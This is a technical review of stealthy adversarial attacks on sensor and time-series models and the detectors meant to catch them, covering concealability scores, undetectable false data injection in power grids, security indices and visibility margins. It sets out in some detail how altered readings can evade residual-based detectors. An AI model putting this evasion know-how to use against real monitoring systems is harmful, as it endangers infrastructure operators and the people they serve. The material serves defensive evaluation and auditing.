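### Scoring an attack that does nothing

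An unchanged recording is useless as an attack, but it should have perfect concealability. It does if the discriminator makes no errors, but false alarms can lower the score. Suppose the discriminator flags 10% of clean recordings, and the test consists entirely of unchanged recordings labelled "attacked". Recall is then 10%, precision is 100% because every flagged recording has that label, and the F1 score is 0.18. This gives a concealability of 0.82, lower than the sum regulariser's 0.878.

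Readers therefore need the false-alarm rate to interpret concealability, but the paper gives only an accuracy above 85% for the discriminators. Readers also need to know what share of the test recordings are altered. A useless discriminator that flags everything gives a concealability of 0 if all the recordings are altered, but 0.33 if half of them are clean. The paper's description suggests that all of them are altered, but it is not conclusive.

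The harmonic mean is meant to penalise an attack that does nothing, but such an attack still scores above zero because classifiers make mistakes on clean data. If a classifier has an F1 score of 0.95, doing nothing has an efficiency of 0.05 and, with an error-free discriminator, a harmonic mean of 0.095. The unregularised attack scored less than 0.095 on nine of the 24 pairs. Because of this limitation in the score, an attacker might have scored better on those pairs by leaving the recordings unchanged.

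Sokerin and colleagues knew that an attack could game the measure by making tiny changes. They chose the iteration and settings with the best harmonic mean. For this attack, however, they considered only results after at least 40 iterations or with an efficiency above 0.9. Otherwise, they explain, they could have selected the first iteration, where the change is too small for the discriminator to detect.

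The rule excludes the most trivial cases, but it counts steps rather than the size of the change, and later steps can undo earlier ones. It may also have put the unregularised attack at a disadvantage. The discriminators' training began with ten steps of 0.03, which can move a reading by at most 0.3, and then used weaker attacks. Forty steps of the same size can move a reading by up to 1.2, so the unregularised attack could grow well past the point where it became obvious.

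Picking the best result also makes every attack in the table look better than it should, since the paper mentions no separate recordings for making the choice. The sum regulariser's result was the best of 24 combinations of step size and weight. But the harmonic regulariser had no weight to tune and did just as well on average, so the extra choices probably don't explain much of the gap.

### The same discriminator guides and scores

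The more serious problem is that Sokerin and colleagues appear to use the same discriminator both to make the attack more hidden and to measure its concealability. They describe it in both roles and mention no separate scorer. The regularised attack therefore has direct access to the network used to score it, and its concealability is really a second efficiency score that measures how well it fools the discriminator.

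A high score is therefore not surprising. *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models* (Kurniawan, Ohsita and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier evaluation in which attackers who knew the detector could evade every detection method tested. The comparison with the smoothed attack is also uneven, because that attack never used the discriminator. The smoothed attack's score of 0.641 may be more informative, even if the researchers chose its settings using the same score.

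An independent discriminator would help test whether the regularised attack evades more than one network. It could be trained on the same unregularised attacks, but with a different architecture or starting weights, and the attacker would have no access to it. If concealability stayed near 0.88, the regularised changes would be hard for detectors of this general type to find. If it fell back towards 0.24, the attack would only have exploited quirks of one network.

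The study trained every discriminator on unregularised attacks, so the training data did not include the changes that the regulariser produces. Training a new discriminator on regularised attacks and testing it on fresh recordings would show whether those attacks leave traces of their own. I expect it would catch more of them, but the paper reports neither step, so I can't tell how many more.

Some of the discriminators seem to have been weak to begin with. Against the convolutional classifier, the unregularised attack scored a perfect 1.0 on one dataset and 0.996 on another, which means the discriminators missed almost every altered recording, even though they had trained on the same kind of attack at other strengths. Discriminators also did poorly with SimBA, a black-box attack that changes readings at random positions. Sokerin and colleagues suggest that such changes have no clear pattern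 for the discriminator to learn.

These results can't be used to judge how an attacker should divide a change among sensors, because the data have only one channel. The allocation share is always 100%, and the altered channel has no others to be inconsistent with. The method would also work on multichannel windows, where a discriminator could learn relations between channels, which might make concealment harder.

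### Detectors that learn from clean recordings

A defender who has never seen an attack can still look for outliers. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks In Time-Series Data*, Abdu-Aguye, Makihara and colleagues (2020) modelled clean recordings using measures of complexity and chaos, then checked whether new recordings fitted the model. They reported detection accuracy of up to 97% on FGSM and BIM attacks.

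That was the best case. When Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar tested the method again in 2023, it produced unusable values on 13 of 85 datasets. Accuracy also depends on the proportion of altered recordings, and their tests of single attacks used equal numbers of clean and altered ones. With that even split, a detector can be 97% accurate and still have a false-alarm rate of up to 6%. If only one window in 1,000 were altered, a 6% rate would produce about 60 false alarms for each altered window.

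Their own detector works on a recurrence plot, a grid in which the entry for times $t$ and $u$ is

$$R_{t,u} = |x_t - x_u|$$

Adversarial changes show up in this grid as small local blemishes. The detector treats the grid as an image and makes two more versions with filters that enlarge or suppress small details. It summarises each of the three versions with two numbers, and flags a recording if the six numbers together lie outside the usual range for clean data.

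The method worked on all 85 datasets and ranked above the 2020 method on all four attacks tested. The paper gives ranks instead of accuracies, so the size of the improvement isn't clear. The attacker also didn't know about the detector, so this test was much easier than the one Sokerin and colleagues used for their discriminators.

Adding the same amount to every reading or turning the recording upside down leaves the recurrence plot unchanged, because the plot depends only on the sizes of the differences between readings. This detector would therefore miss an offset of ten standard deviations, although a simple limit on the readings would catch it. For multichannel data, Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar suggest computing the six numbers for each channel and joining them into one list. That would still miss an attack that flipped one of two ankle channels that normally rise and fall together.

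More recently, in *ReLATE+*, Kocal, Gungor and colleagues (2025) built a detector for multichannel data from clean recordings in six datasets with 3 to 24 channels. One part detects unusual frequencies over the whole recording, and the other detects brief local disturbances. Each part flags a share of the recordings in a batch, and the detector uses the higher share. It labels the batch clean if that share is below 13%, fully attacked if it is above 87%, and partly attacked if it is in between.

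The detector correctly labelled 40 of 42 fully attacked batches, one for each combination of dataset and attack. Seven of those successes are meaningless because they came from the BasicMotions dataset, where the detector also flagged every clean recording and so would have labelled any batch fully attacked. Without that dataset, it labelled 33 of 35 correctly, which is still good.

Both failures involved DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's prediction. On NATOPS, the dataset with 24 channels, the detector flagged 15.6% of the attacked recordings and 12.2% of the clean ones. That is hardly better than chance, yet the detector flagged at least 90% of the recordings altered by each of the other six attacks. This supports the intuition that smaller changes are harder to detect, at least with this detector.

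Labelling a batch is also easier than judging a single window. On the dataset with the fewest false alarms, the detector flagged about 4% of clean recordings. If an attacker altered one recording in twenty and the detector caught every one, the share flagged would rise to only 8.5%, which is below the 13% limit, so the batch would still be labelled clean. That limit is just above the 12.2% that the detector flagged on two of the clean datasets, so it may not suit new data.

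### When the detector is the target

The early evidence on attacked detectors comes from *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022), in which Tariq, Le and Woo used FGSM and PGD to attack several deep-learning detectors. The data came from spacecraft, servers and a simulated system, and had up to 55 channels. The attacks could change each z-scored reading by at most 0.1, yet the performance of some detectors fell to as low as 0%.

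Tariq and colleagues considered attacks in both directions, hiding real anomalies and making normal readings look anomalous, so their results don't necessarily mean that the detectors stopped raising alarms. In their example from a Korean satellite, small changes caused a detector in use at the space agency to flag the entire input, which an operator would certainly notice.

F1 doesn't distinguish well between a detector that flags everything and one that flags nothing. About 1% of the satellite data is anomalous, so the first gets an F1 score of about 0.02 and the second gets 0. Both scores look like total failure, but only the second detector helps an attacker who wants to stay hidden. A study of stealth should report missed anomalies and false alarms separately.

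By 2026, researchers were still treating this weakness as unsolved, but some had moved on to guarantees. Liu and colleagues call the two directions evasion and availability attacks, and their defence covers both. Besides the conversion from L2 to DTW distance, it involves a change to the anomaly score. The detector scores many noisy copies of a window and uses a percentile of those scores. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the detector uses percentile $p$, then after any alteration with an L2 norm of at most $r$, the new score lies between the original window's scores at percentiles

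$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

If the detector uses the median and both $r$ and $\sigma$ are 0.5, the two percentiles are the 16th and the 84th. If at least 84% of the noisy copies of a faulty recording score above the threshold, no alteration of size $r$ can hide the fault. The detector estimates these percentiles from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

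For a normal recording, the same guarantee also helps an attacker. No alteration within the radius will set off the alarm, which suits a defender concerned about false alarms. But if the recording also feeds an activity recogniser, someone attacking the recogniser could make any change within the radius and be almost certain that this detector would miss it. One network may therefore not be able to serve as both a robust anomaly detector and a sensitive tampering alarm.

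### Finding the altered device

In a 2023 preprint, Kurniawan and colleagues test whether a defender can tell which part of a wearable system an attacker has changed. They use MHEALTH, the dataset behind the activity recogniser in the earlier examples. The attacker controls one of three devices and can change all of its readings. The chest device has 5 channels, and the ankle and wrist devices have 9 each. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2024) later published a journal version under nearly the same title.

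The method relies on a recogniser that still works when some inputs are missing:

1. The recogniser estimates the probability of each activity from all three devices.
2. It repeats this three times, leaving out a different device each time.
3. If leaving out a device changes the probability of a predicted activity by more than a set amount, the method flags that device.

The reasoning is that a compromised device has to change the answer but can't influence an estimate made without its data. With suitable thresholds, the method missed fewer than 3% of attacked windows and had a false-alarm rate of at most 6%. These figures cover only successful attacks.

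Kurniawan and colleagues report an average recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.72 for identifying the altered sensors. For every 100 altered sensors, the method flagged about 92, along with 36 unaltered ones. The recall may be an underestimate. In the paper's breakdown by true and target activity, all but eight entries are 1.00 and the lowest is 0.79, so a plain average would exceed 0.99.

Precision varied much more. It fell to 0.22 when the attacker used the chest device to make lying down look like knee bending. Flagging all three devices every time would also give 0.22 (5/23) if precision were counted by channel. So in this case the method detected that something was wrong but apparently did not identify which device was responsible.

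This is direct evidence that a change confined to one device can stand out. It also goes against the single-sensor preprint's argument that attacking fewer sensors leaves a smaller footprint. Confining the change to one device makes the attack detectable here because the other two devices still support the true activity. If all three devices pushed towards the same wrong answer, leaving one out might change very little, but Kurniawan and colleagues didn't test that.

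However, the method detects an altered device by its effect on the answer, without checking whether its readings are unusual. It can therefore catch a barely visible alteration that changes the answer, but may miss a very large one that doesn't. The paper doesn't report how large the alterations were. The experiment also altered whole devices, so it doesn't show how well the method would find a single altered gyroscope or magnetometer.

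An attacker can still choose a target activity that data from the remaining devices doesn't rule out. Recall was lowest, at 0.79, when the attack used the wrist device to make standing look like sitting. Without the wrist device, the recogniser often rates sitting as plausible, so the two estimates agree. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest adding sensors so that the system can distinguish every activity even with one device missing.

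## Detector evidence per unit of harm

A low alarm rate means little unless we also know how much harm the attack did, since an attack that does nothing also raises few alarms. If attack A gives a detector half as much evidence as attack B but does only a tenth of the harm, A produces five times as much evidence per unit of harm. An attacker who needs to do a certain amount of harm would therefore be better hidden using B.

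Stealth can be treated as the ratio of the evidence a change must give the detector to the harm it does. For small changes, doubling the perturbation roughly doubles both the harm to the model's output and the whitened distance that the detector responds to, so the ratio depends on the direction of the change and not on its size.

### Changes that leave no evidence

A harmful change can leave no evidence at all, and the best-known example comes from electricity grids. Control centres estimate the state of a grid from meter readings with the model

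$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $z$ is the vector of readings, $x$ is the state (usually the voltage angle at each junction, or bus), $H$ converts a state into the readings it should produce, and $e$ is noise. The detector computes the readings $H\hat x$ that the estimated state $\hat x$ should have produced and raises an alarm if $\|z - H\hat x\|$ exceeds a threshold.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that adding $Hc$ to the readings leaves this residual unchanged for any $c$. The estimate moves from $\hat x$ to $\hat x + c$, so the new residual is

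$$z + Hc - H(\hat x + c) = z - H\hat x$$

The altered readings fit a different state of the grid perfectly, so there is no inconsistency for the detector to flag. In this model, that is true no matter how much energy the change has.

Sandberg, Teixeira and Johansson, in *On Security Indices for State Estimators in Power Networks*, give an example with four buses and five meters. One meter measures the power fed into the grid at bus 1, and another measures the flow from bus 1 to bus 3. Raising only the first reading by 1 shifts the residual by 0.63. Raising both by 1 doubles the energy of the change but is undetectable. The residual stays the same because the readings now match a grid in which one more unit of power enters at bus 1 and flows to bus 3.

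Liu, Ning and Reiter point out that to do this, an attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and equipment failures, and must be able to alter the right meters. The proof also assumes a linear model, and Sandberg and colleagues warn that on a real grid, a very large change can set off the alarm even if it fits that model.

A nonlinear model doesn't necessarily remove the blind spot. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that residual tests can also miss altered readings that satisfy the full nonlinear equations.

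Detectors outside grids also have blind directions. A linear detector that reduces 23 channel readings to eight residuals is unaffected by changes in at least 15 independent directions. An attacker can use these directions only if changes along them affect the model's output.

### Counting the sensors an attacker needs

One way to grade this weakness is to count the readings an attacker would have to alter to stay hidden. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, use an electric motor to explain why altering one is often not enough. The motor's speed limits the torque it can produce, so an attacker who alters only the speed reading may create an impossible combination, and would then have to alter the torque reading too.

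Sandberg and colleagues define the security index of reading $k$ as the smallest number of readings an attacker must alter, including $k$ itself, to change $k$ without affecting the residual:

$$\alpha_k = \min_c \|Hc\|_0 \quad \text{subject to } (Hc)_k = 1$$

These are the indices in the five-meter example:

| Reading | Security index | Readings to alter |
|---|---|---|
| Power in at bus 1 | 2 | this one and the flow from 1 to 3 |
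| Flow from 1 to 3 | 2 | this one and the power in at bus 1 |
| Flow from 1 to 2 | 3 | this one, the flow from 2 to 1 and the power in at bus 1 |
| Flow from 2 to 1 | 3 | this one, the flow from 1 to 2 and the power in at bus 1 |
| Flow from 2 to 4 | 1 | this one only |

The last row makes sense because no other meter provides information about bus 4. In the first row, altering two readings is enough, which is more surprising because the estimate of the power entering at bus 1 draws on four of the five readings and so looks well cross-checked. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the usual redundancy analysis is not a suitable test of security.

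The hidden change that alters the fewest meters doesn't always use the least energy. Raising the power reading at bus 1 by 1 takes an energy of 2 with changes to two meters, but 1.67 with changes to four. Neither option affects the residual, so both are perfectly hidden from this detector, and neither the meter count nor the energy indicates which is harder for it to detect.

Large grids can have low indices too. In simulations of a 300-bus grid with 1,122 meters, Liu, Ning and Reiter found that an attacker could usually set one state variable to a chosen false value by altering only 10 meters. They also proved that an undetectable change always exists if the attacker controls more meters than the number of readings minus the number of state variables. In the five-meter example, which has three unknown voltage angles, controlling any three meters would be enough.

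Hendrickx, Johansson and colleagues (2012) proved in *Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks* that computing the index is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. They also found an efficient exact method for grids in which every line flow and every bus is metered.

A count also treats all sensors as equally hard to reach. On the activity recogniser, the ankle device alone supplies nine channels, so an index of nine could mean breaking into only one device. The index covers only changes that leave no evidence, and it doesn't measure how much damage they do.

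### The most harm for a given amount of evidence

In practice an attacker doesn't need a residual of exactly zero, because a small one won't set off the alarm either. Teixeira, Sandberg and Johansson, in *Strategic Stealthy Attacks*, therefore ask how much harm an attack can do while the energy of the residual stays within a limit. They call the answer the output-to-output gain:

$$\gamma = \sup_a \|y_p\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to } \|y_r\|_2^2 \le 1$$

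Here $a$ is the attack, $y_r$ is the detector's residual over time, and $y_p$ is a signal that measures poor performance, such as the distance between a machine's position and its target. A high gain means that an attack can cause a lot of harm while producing only a small residual.

The gain can be infinite. In the paper's numerical example, an attack shifts the residual by 1 at the first step and by nothing after that. If the performance signal matches the residual closely enough, the harm also stops and the gain is 4. But if the performance signal gives one part of the system an extra weight of 0.01, the harm continues at 0.01 and then doubles at every step. It exceeds 10 after ten steps and 10,000 after twenty, with no further evidence in the residual.

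Such an attack relies on an accurate model of the system. Teixeira and colleagues show that an attacker who must allow for even a tiny error in the modelled dynamics can lose the guarantee of unlimited harm. An infinite gain also makes it hard for an engineer to compare two designs, since both may have one. Anand and colleagues describe later versions of the measure that keep the gain finite more often, either by capping the attack's energy or by requiring the system to return to its resting state. *Impact analysis of hidden faults in nonlinear control systems using output-to-output gain* (Seifullaev and Teixeira, 2025) extends the measure to some nonlinear systems.

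The infinite-horizon gain leaves out noise because noise alone would eventually produce unlimited residual energy, so the gain has no associated false-alarm rate. Bai and colleagues account for noise directly and calculate the largest increase in estimation error that an attack can cause at each level of their $\epsilon$-stealthiness, but only for attacks on a machine's commands.

### The visibility margin

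Chebolu and colleagues apply the same idea to learned models and detectors. Their visibility margin is the least evidence that a change must reveal per unit of harm to the model's output:

$$\Gamma_M = \inf_{u_M^\top b \,=\, 1} \sqrt{(J_M b)^\top\, \Omega^{-1}\, (J_M b)}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $M$ is the set of sensors the attacker controls.
- $b$ lists the attacker's adjustments, such as an offset for each of those sensors.
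- $u_M$ is the gradient of the model's output, which gives the harm done by a small amount of each adjustment. The condition $u_M^\top b = 1$ fixes the total harm at one unit.
- $J_M$ is the Jacobian of the detector, which gives the effect of each adjustment on each residual.
- $\Omega$ is the covariance of the residuals in normal data, so the square root is the whitened distance of the shift in the residuals.

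If some harmful adjustment has no effect on the residuals, the margin is 0. Otherwise it has a closed form:

$$\Gamma_M^2 = \frac{1}{u_M^\top A_M^\dagger u_M} \qquad A_M = J_M^\top\, \Omega^{-1} J_M$$

The matrix $A_M$ describes how strongly the detector responds to each combination of adjustments, and $A_M^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when $A_M$ is invertible. The margin is roughly the reciprocal of the output-to-output gain. For a single output at a single moment, Teixeira and colleagues' definition would give a gain of $1/\Gamma_M^2$.

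The residuals of the two ankle sensors have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95. If the attacker can offset both sensors, $J_M$ is the identity matrix and $A_M^\dagger$ is the covariance matrix, so $\Gamma_M^2 = 1/(u^\top \Omega u)$. If the model uses the normalised sum of the two sensors, $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt 2$. This sum has a variance of 1.95, so the margin is $1/\sqrt{1.95} \approx 0.72$. The normalised difference has a variance of 0.05 and a margin of about 4.5.

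| Model reads | Attacker controls | Margin | Largest possible gap at one unit of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised sum | both sensors | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| One sensor | both sensors | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| One sensor | that sensor only | 3.2 | 0.89 |
| Normalised difference | both sensors | 4.5 | 0.97 |

(The last column gives the most by which any detector's detection rate could exceed its false-alarm rate.)

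The two middle rows show why the choice of sensors matters. Although the model ignores the second sensor, an attacker who can alter it is much harder to detect. Raising the first sensor by 1 and the second by 0.95 keeps their readings consistent with each other. This change has nearly twice the energy of raising the first sensor alone, but it gives the detector less than a third of the evidence. An allocation score would show only that the change involved two sensors instead of one.

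If the margin is above 0, the evidence still adds up over repeated independent steps. In a linear system with a margin of exactly 0, the evidence stays at zero however long the attack lasts.

The margin also depends on how we measure harm. If we measured each output in standard deviations of its normal variation, the sum and the difference would both have a margin of 1, because the sum normally varies more. The figures of 0.72 and 4.5 are useful only if a change of one unit matters equally in both models. Chebolu and colleagues standardise their models' outputs for the same reason, although a change of one standard deviation in cooler condition may not do as much harm as one in pump condition.

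### Blind spots on a hydraulic rig

The main experiment uses 2,205 operating cycles from the 17-channel hydraulic test rig. Five summary numbers per channel, such as the mean and the maximum, give 85 features. Models use these features to assess the condition of the cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. The detector monitors the eight combinations of features that vary least in normal data.

This detector flagged 82.8% of random single-channel corruptions. But when Chebolu and colleagues checked sets of one to four channels, it was blind to first order on 64.7% of the pairs of a task and a sensor set, meaning that a very small harmful change would have no effect on the residuals, although a larger one might. Both results can hold because a random change nearly always has some component the detector can detect, while an attacker can choose a change with no such component.

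The attacker can adjust the gain and offset of each channel, so four channels give eight adjustments. With at most four residuals, many channel sets have more adjustments than residuals, and at least 98.9% of the pairs were blind. This can't explain blind pairs with eight residuals, because no set has more than eight adjustments. Those residuals probably overlap or leave some channels out. Monitoring all 85 directions removed every exact blind spot, but adding directions tends to make a joint test weaker in each one.

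The same sensors can be safe for one task and risky for another. For one pair of channels, a temperature sensor and a vibration sensor, the margin varied by a factor of about 455 across the four tasks:

| Task | Margin (millionths) | Harm achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Cooler | 169 | 0.0008 |
| Pump | 2.31 | 0.0185 |
| Valve | 0.573 | 0.0794 |
| Accumulator | 0.371 | 0.1301 |

Harm is the change in the model's standardised output when the attack uses its full budget. For the last three tasks, the product of margin and harm is nearly the same. This suggests that all three attacks used much the same barely visible direction and that the models differ mainly in how strongly they respond to it.

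These margins can't be converted into detection rates like those for the ankle sensors. The hydraulic detector adds up squared residuals without dividing them by their normal variances, so its evidence isn't measured in standard deviations. A margin of a few millionths isn't necessarily negligible, because the residuals may normally be tiny too.

### Fewer alarms or more harm

Chebolu and colleagues then compared two ways to hide an attack from the detector. The generic attack follows the direction the detector responds to least, regardless of the effect on the model, while the task-conditioned attack follows the direction with the least detector evidence per unit of harm. Both used the same channels and limits. An error is harmful here if the attack changes a correct prediction to one that overstates a component's health.

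| Attack | Median alarm rate | Harmful errors caused |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 36.5% | 5.1–7.3% |
| Task-conditioned | 49.2% | 11.9–16.9% |

The generic attack is stealthier by alarm rate, but the task-conditioned attack caused more harmful errors on all five splits of the data and more harmful errors without an alarm on four of them. Dividing the alarm rates by the error rates gives roughly five to seven alarms per harmful error for the generic attack and three to four for the task-conditioned attack. These ratios are approximate because the alarm rates also varied between splits.

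An attack that followed the model's gradient without accounting for the detector caused the most harmful errors, but it set off the alarm in at least 94.8% of cases on every split, so neither harm nor detector evidence is a good guide on its own.

The task-conditioned attack wasn't well hidden in absolute terms either. The detector flagged about half of its attempts, compared with a false-alarm rate of 3.18%. The attack's advantage over the generic one came mainly at the smaller budgets, from 0.1 to 0.5. At larger budgets, both attacks set off more alarms and the difference between them shrank.

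Even a budget of 0.5 would let an attacker scale one channel by 50%, or shift it by half the standard deviation of its cycle averages. Even if this detector didn't flag the change, a technician looking at a plot could well notice a pressure trace that had grown by half.

### Neural detectors and crop yields

Chebolu and colleagues tested the neural detectors GDN, which uses a graph neural network to model relations between sensors, and TranAD, which uses a transformer. Neither had exact blind spots, but on one split of the hydraulic data, margins ranged from 0.0029 to 1,138 for GDN and from 0.010 to 3,112 for TranAD. The absence of exact blind spots is therefore not very reassuring, because some harmful changes gave these detectors hundreds of thousands of times less evidence than others.

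Combinations of sensors and tasks with lower margins also tended to have more harmful errors that raised no alarm. The rank correlation between margin and these errors was negative on all four splits, from −0.68 to −0.23 for GDN and from −0.66 to −0.33 for TranAD. The task-conditioned attack exposed 24–34 of the 128 combinations as vulnerable with GDN and 24–39 with TranAD, depending on the split. On the one split with a reported comparison, the generic attack exposed only 12 with GDN and 19 with TranAD.

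The other dataset is a panel of Indian crop yields with five sources: rainfall, temperature, irrigated area, nitrogen fertiliser and acreage. A linear detector had harmful blind spots for six of the 31 possible sets of sources. Checking fertiliser use directly left two of these, and checking acreage directly removed them all.

An independent check can never lower a model's margin, but it may not raise the margin of the model in question. Suppose a third sensor, which the attacker can't reach, measures the normalised sum of the two ankle sensors with an error variance of 1. The margin of the model that reads the sum would rise from 0.72 to 1.23, while the margin of the model that reads the difference would stay at 4.5. Counting the sensors that cross-check each other wouldn't show which model benefits.

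### Deciding what to audit

The intended use of the margin is to help a defender choose which sensors to check first. Each margin takes about 85 microseconds to compute, around 70 times less than running one optimised attack. To test this use, Chebolu and colleagues ranked 680 cases, each a combination of sensors, task and operating state. A search for attacks had found 94 in which an attacker could cause a harmful error without an alarm. The table gives the median number of these failures that each ranking found:

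| Ranking | 10 checks | 25 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| Closeness to the alarm threshold | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Size of the task gradient | 4 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| Visibility margin | 4 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

Ranking cases by margin clearly worked better than ranking them by closeness to the alarm threshold, which after 50 checks had found fewer failures than random order. However, random order's median of zero failures after ten checks looks unlucky, because with failures in 94 of 680 cases, ten random checks should find about 1.4 on average.

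The margin did no better than the task gradient, which measures how strongly the model responds to the attacker's adjustments and does not involve the detector. In a paired comparison at ten checks, the margin found an average of 0.6 more failures, with an interval from 0 to 1.8. At 100 checks, the margin's median was one failure lower. A defender who only wants a list of sensors to audit could use the gradient and lose very little.

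In principle, ranking by gradient and ranking by margin can give very different results. The model that reads the sum of the ankle sensors and the one that reads their difference have gradients of equal size, so a gradient ranking can't separate them, but their margins differ by a factor of six. One possible reason the two rankings tied on the hydraulic rig is that the margin doesn't account for how large an adjustment the attacker needs. In the typical case, the least visible way to do one unit of harm needed an adjustment of size 11.4, while the audit allowed at most 0.5. The gradient ranking favours cases where a small adjustment does a lot of harm, which may make up for leaving out the detector.

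### How far the margin can be trusted

The margin describes very small changes, and its accuracy for larger ones varies. On the crop data, Chebolu and colleagues searched for the least evidence that would produce a harm of 0.01, and the result typically differed from the margin's prediction by about 5%. But when they pooled different operating states and attacks on the hydraulic rig, the rank correlation between margin and harm was −0.075. So they use the margin to rank cases for checking, not to estimate the probability of failure.

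Some of the error comes from using one average operating cycle to compute the margin and then attacking many different cycles. A direction that is invisible on the average cycle may be visible on another. For the activity recogniser, averaging over running and lying down would probably give an even worse approximation, although nobody has tested the margin on wearables.

The main attacks also assume white-box access to both the model and the detector. In further tests, the attacker practised on substitute models instead. The median harm was 0.155 with white-box access, 0.058 to 0.156 with substitutes of the same architecture, and 0.089 with a substitute of a different architecture. The predicted evidence stayed very low in all these tests, so white-box access doesn't seem essential. But the tests covered only pairs of channels and used predicted evidence instead of actual alarm rates.

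The study also used only two datasets, didn't include attackers who change which sensors they control over time, and didn't limit the attacks to readings that the rig could physically produce. A defender who checked for impossible readings could rule out some of the low-margin changes, which would make the real system safer than its margins suggest.

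## Comparing stealth claims fairly

Researchers usually average the size of an attack's changes over only the windows where it succeeds, so the average depends on which windows those are. Two attacks can have very different averages even if they make changes of the same size on every window where both succeed.

### Averages that leave out the failures

Suppose ten windows need changes of size 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 before the model gives a wrong answer. A weak attack succeeds on the easiest seven, with an average change of 4. A strong attack succeeds on all ten, with an average change of 5.5. The weak attack looks stealthier only because it failed on the three hardest windows. Even if the strong attack's changes were 10% smaller on every window, they would average 4.95, which is still above 4.

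The average sizes of attacks on the activity recogniser have this problem because each average covers only the windows on which the attack succeeded, which were 6% for FGSM and 88.6% for PGD.

One remedy is to average only over windows where both attacks succeed, which gives 4 for each. This is fair, but it ignores the strong attack's three extra successes. A plot of success against budget includes them. If $d_i$ is the smallest change with which an attack succeeds on window $i$, and is infinite if it fails, then

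$$\text{success}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[d_i \le \epsilon]$$

The two curves coincide up to a budget of 7, where both reach 70%. Beyond that, the weak attack's curve stays flat and the strong attack's rises to 100%.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends extending the plot until the attack always succeeds. It allows summarizing unbounded attacks by their mean or median perturbation size, but only because those attacks should always succeed. For attacks with a fixed limit, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) searches for the smallest limit at which the attack succeeds on each input.

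*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) summarises such curves by an area. In the ten-window example, this amounts to averaging over all ten windows and counting each failure as 10, the largest budget. The weak attack then scores 5.8 and the strong one 5.5, which is the right order.

A success rate at one budget can also mislead, because the curves of success rate against budget can cross for different attacks. If one attack needs a change of 2 on every window, and another needs 1 on half the windows and 4 on the rest, the second succeeds more often at a budget of 1 but less often at a budget of 2. Scionis and colleagues found a similar instability when they ranked image classifiers by robustness. On ImageNet, changing the L-infinity budget moved each of the ten models at least two places in the ranking.

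A fair comparison also gives each attack the same amount of computation, since a longer search can find a smaller change. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists unequal amounts of computation among the reasons published attacks are hard to compare. Scionis and colleagues measure computation by counting passes through the model, which would work equally well for sensor data.

### One false-alarm rate for every comparison

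A detection rate means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate. Over a day of ten-second windows, a false-alarm rate of 5% gives 432 false alarms, and a rate of 0.1% gives about nine.

The choice can change which attack looks stealthier. Suppose a detector's scores on clean windows follow a standard normal distribution. A steady attack raises the score of every window by 2, while a patchy attack raises the scores of 30% of windows by 6 and leaves the rest unchanged.

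| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Steady attack detected | Patchy attack detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 432 | 64% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 14% | 30% |

The patchy attack is stealthier at the low threshold and the steady attack is stealthier at the high one. If two papers each tested one of these attacks at a different threshold, a reader could reach either conclusion. Few people would tolerate 432 false alarms a day, so the second row is probably more relevant to a wearable.

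Researchers should measure the false-alarm rate on clean test data, because the rate they aimed for may not be the one they get. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues tried four threshold rules on the Melbourne pedestrian counts:

| Threshold rule | Measured false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Three standard deviations | 4.7% |
| Five standard deviations | 0.6% |
| Set once for 1% on past data | 2.4% |
| Set for 1% and adjusted over time | 1.1% |

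On hourly data, the first rule gives about one false alarm a day and the second about one a week. The third gives more than twice as many false alarms as intended because pedestrian activity changed after the calibration period, so the researchers compared detectors at a measured false-alarm rate of 1.1%.

The choice of detection score also affects how stealthy an attack appears. Some studies use a point-adjusted F1 score, which counts a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any moment of it. In the Melbourne study, CUSUM scored 0.91 on this measure against the optimised attack, although in the typical run it failed to detect the attack within a week. The twin with the conservation law scored 0.96. On a stricter F1 score, which accounts for how close the alarms are to the attack, CUSUM scored 0.11 and the twin scored 0.57.

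### Impact against time between false alarms

Even at a fixed false-alarm rate, a detection rate is uninformative if the attacker knows the threshold and always stays below it, because the rate is then zero for every detector. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposed measuring how much harm such an attacker can do.

Their measure is a curve with one point for each threshold. The vertical axis shows the greatest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause. The horizontal axis shows the expected time between false alarms, estimated as

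$$\frac{\text{time observed without an attack}}{\text{number of false alarms}}$$

A lower curve means a better detector. The attacker makes a new attack for each threshold, whereas the more common ROC curve, which plots detection rate against false-alarm rate, is computed with the same attacks at every threshold. The time between false alarms is also easier to interpret than a percentage. With ten-second windows, a false-alarm rate of 5% means one false alarm every 200 seconds, and 0.1% means one every 2.8 hours.

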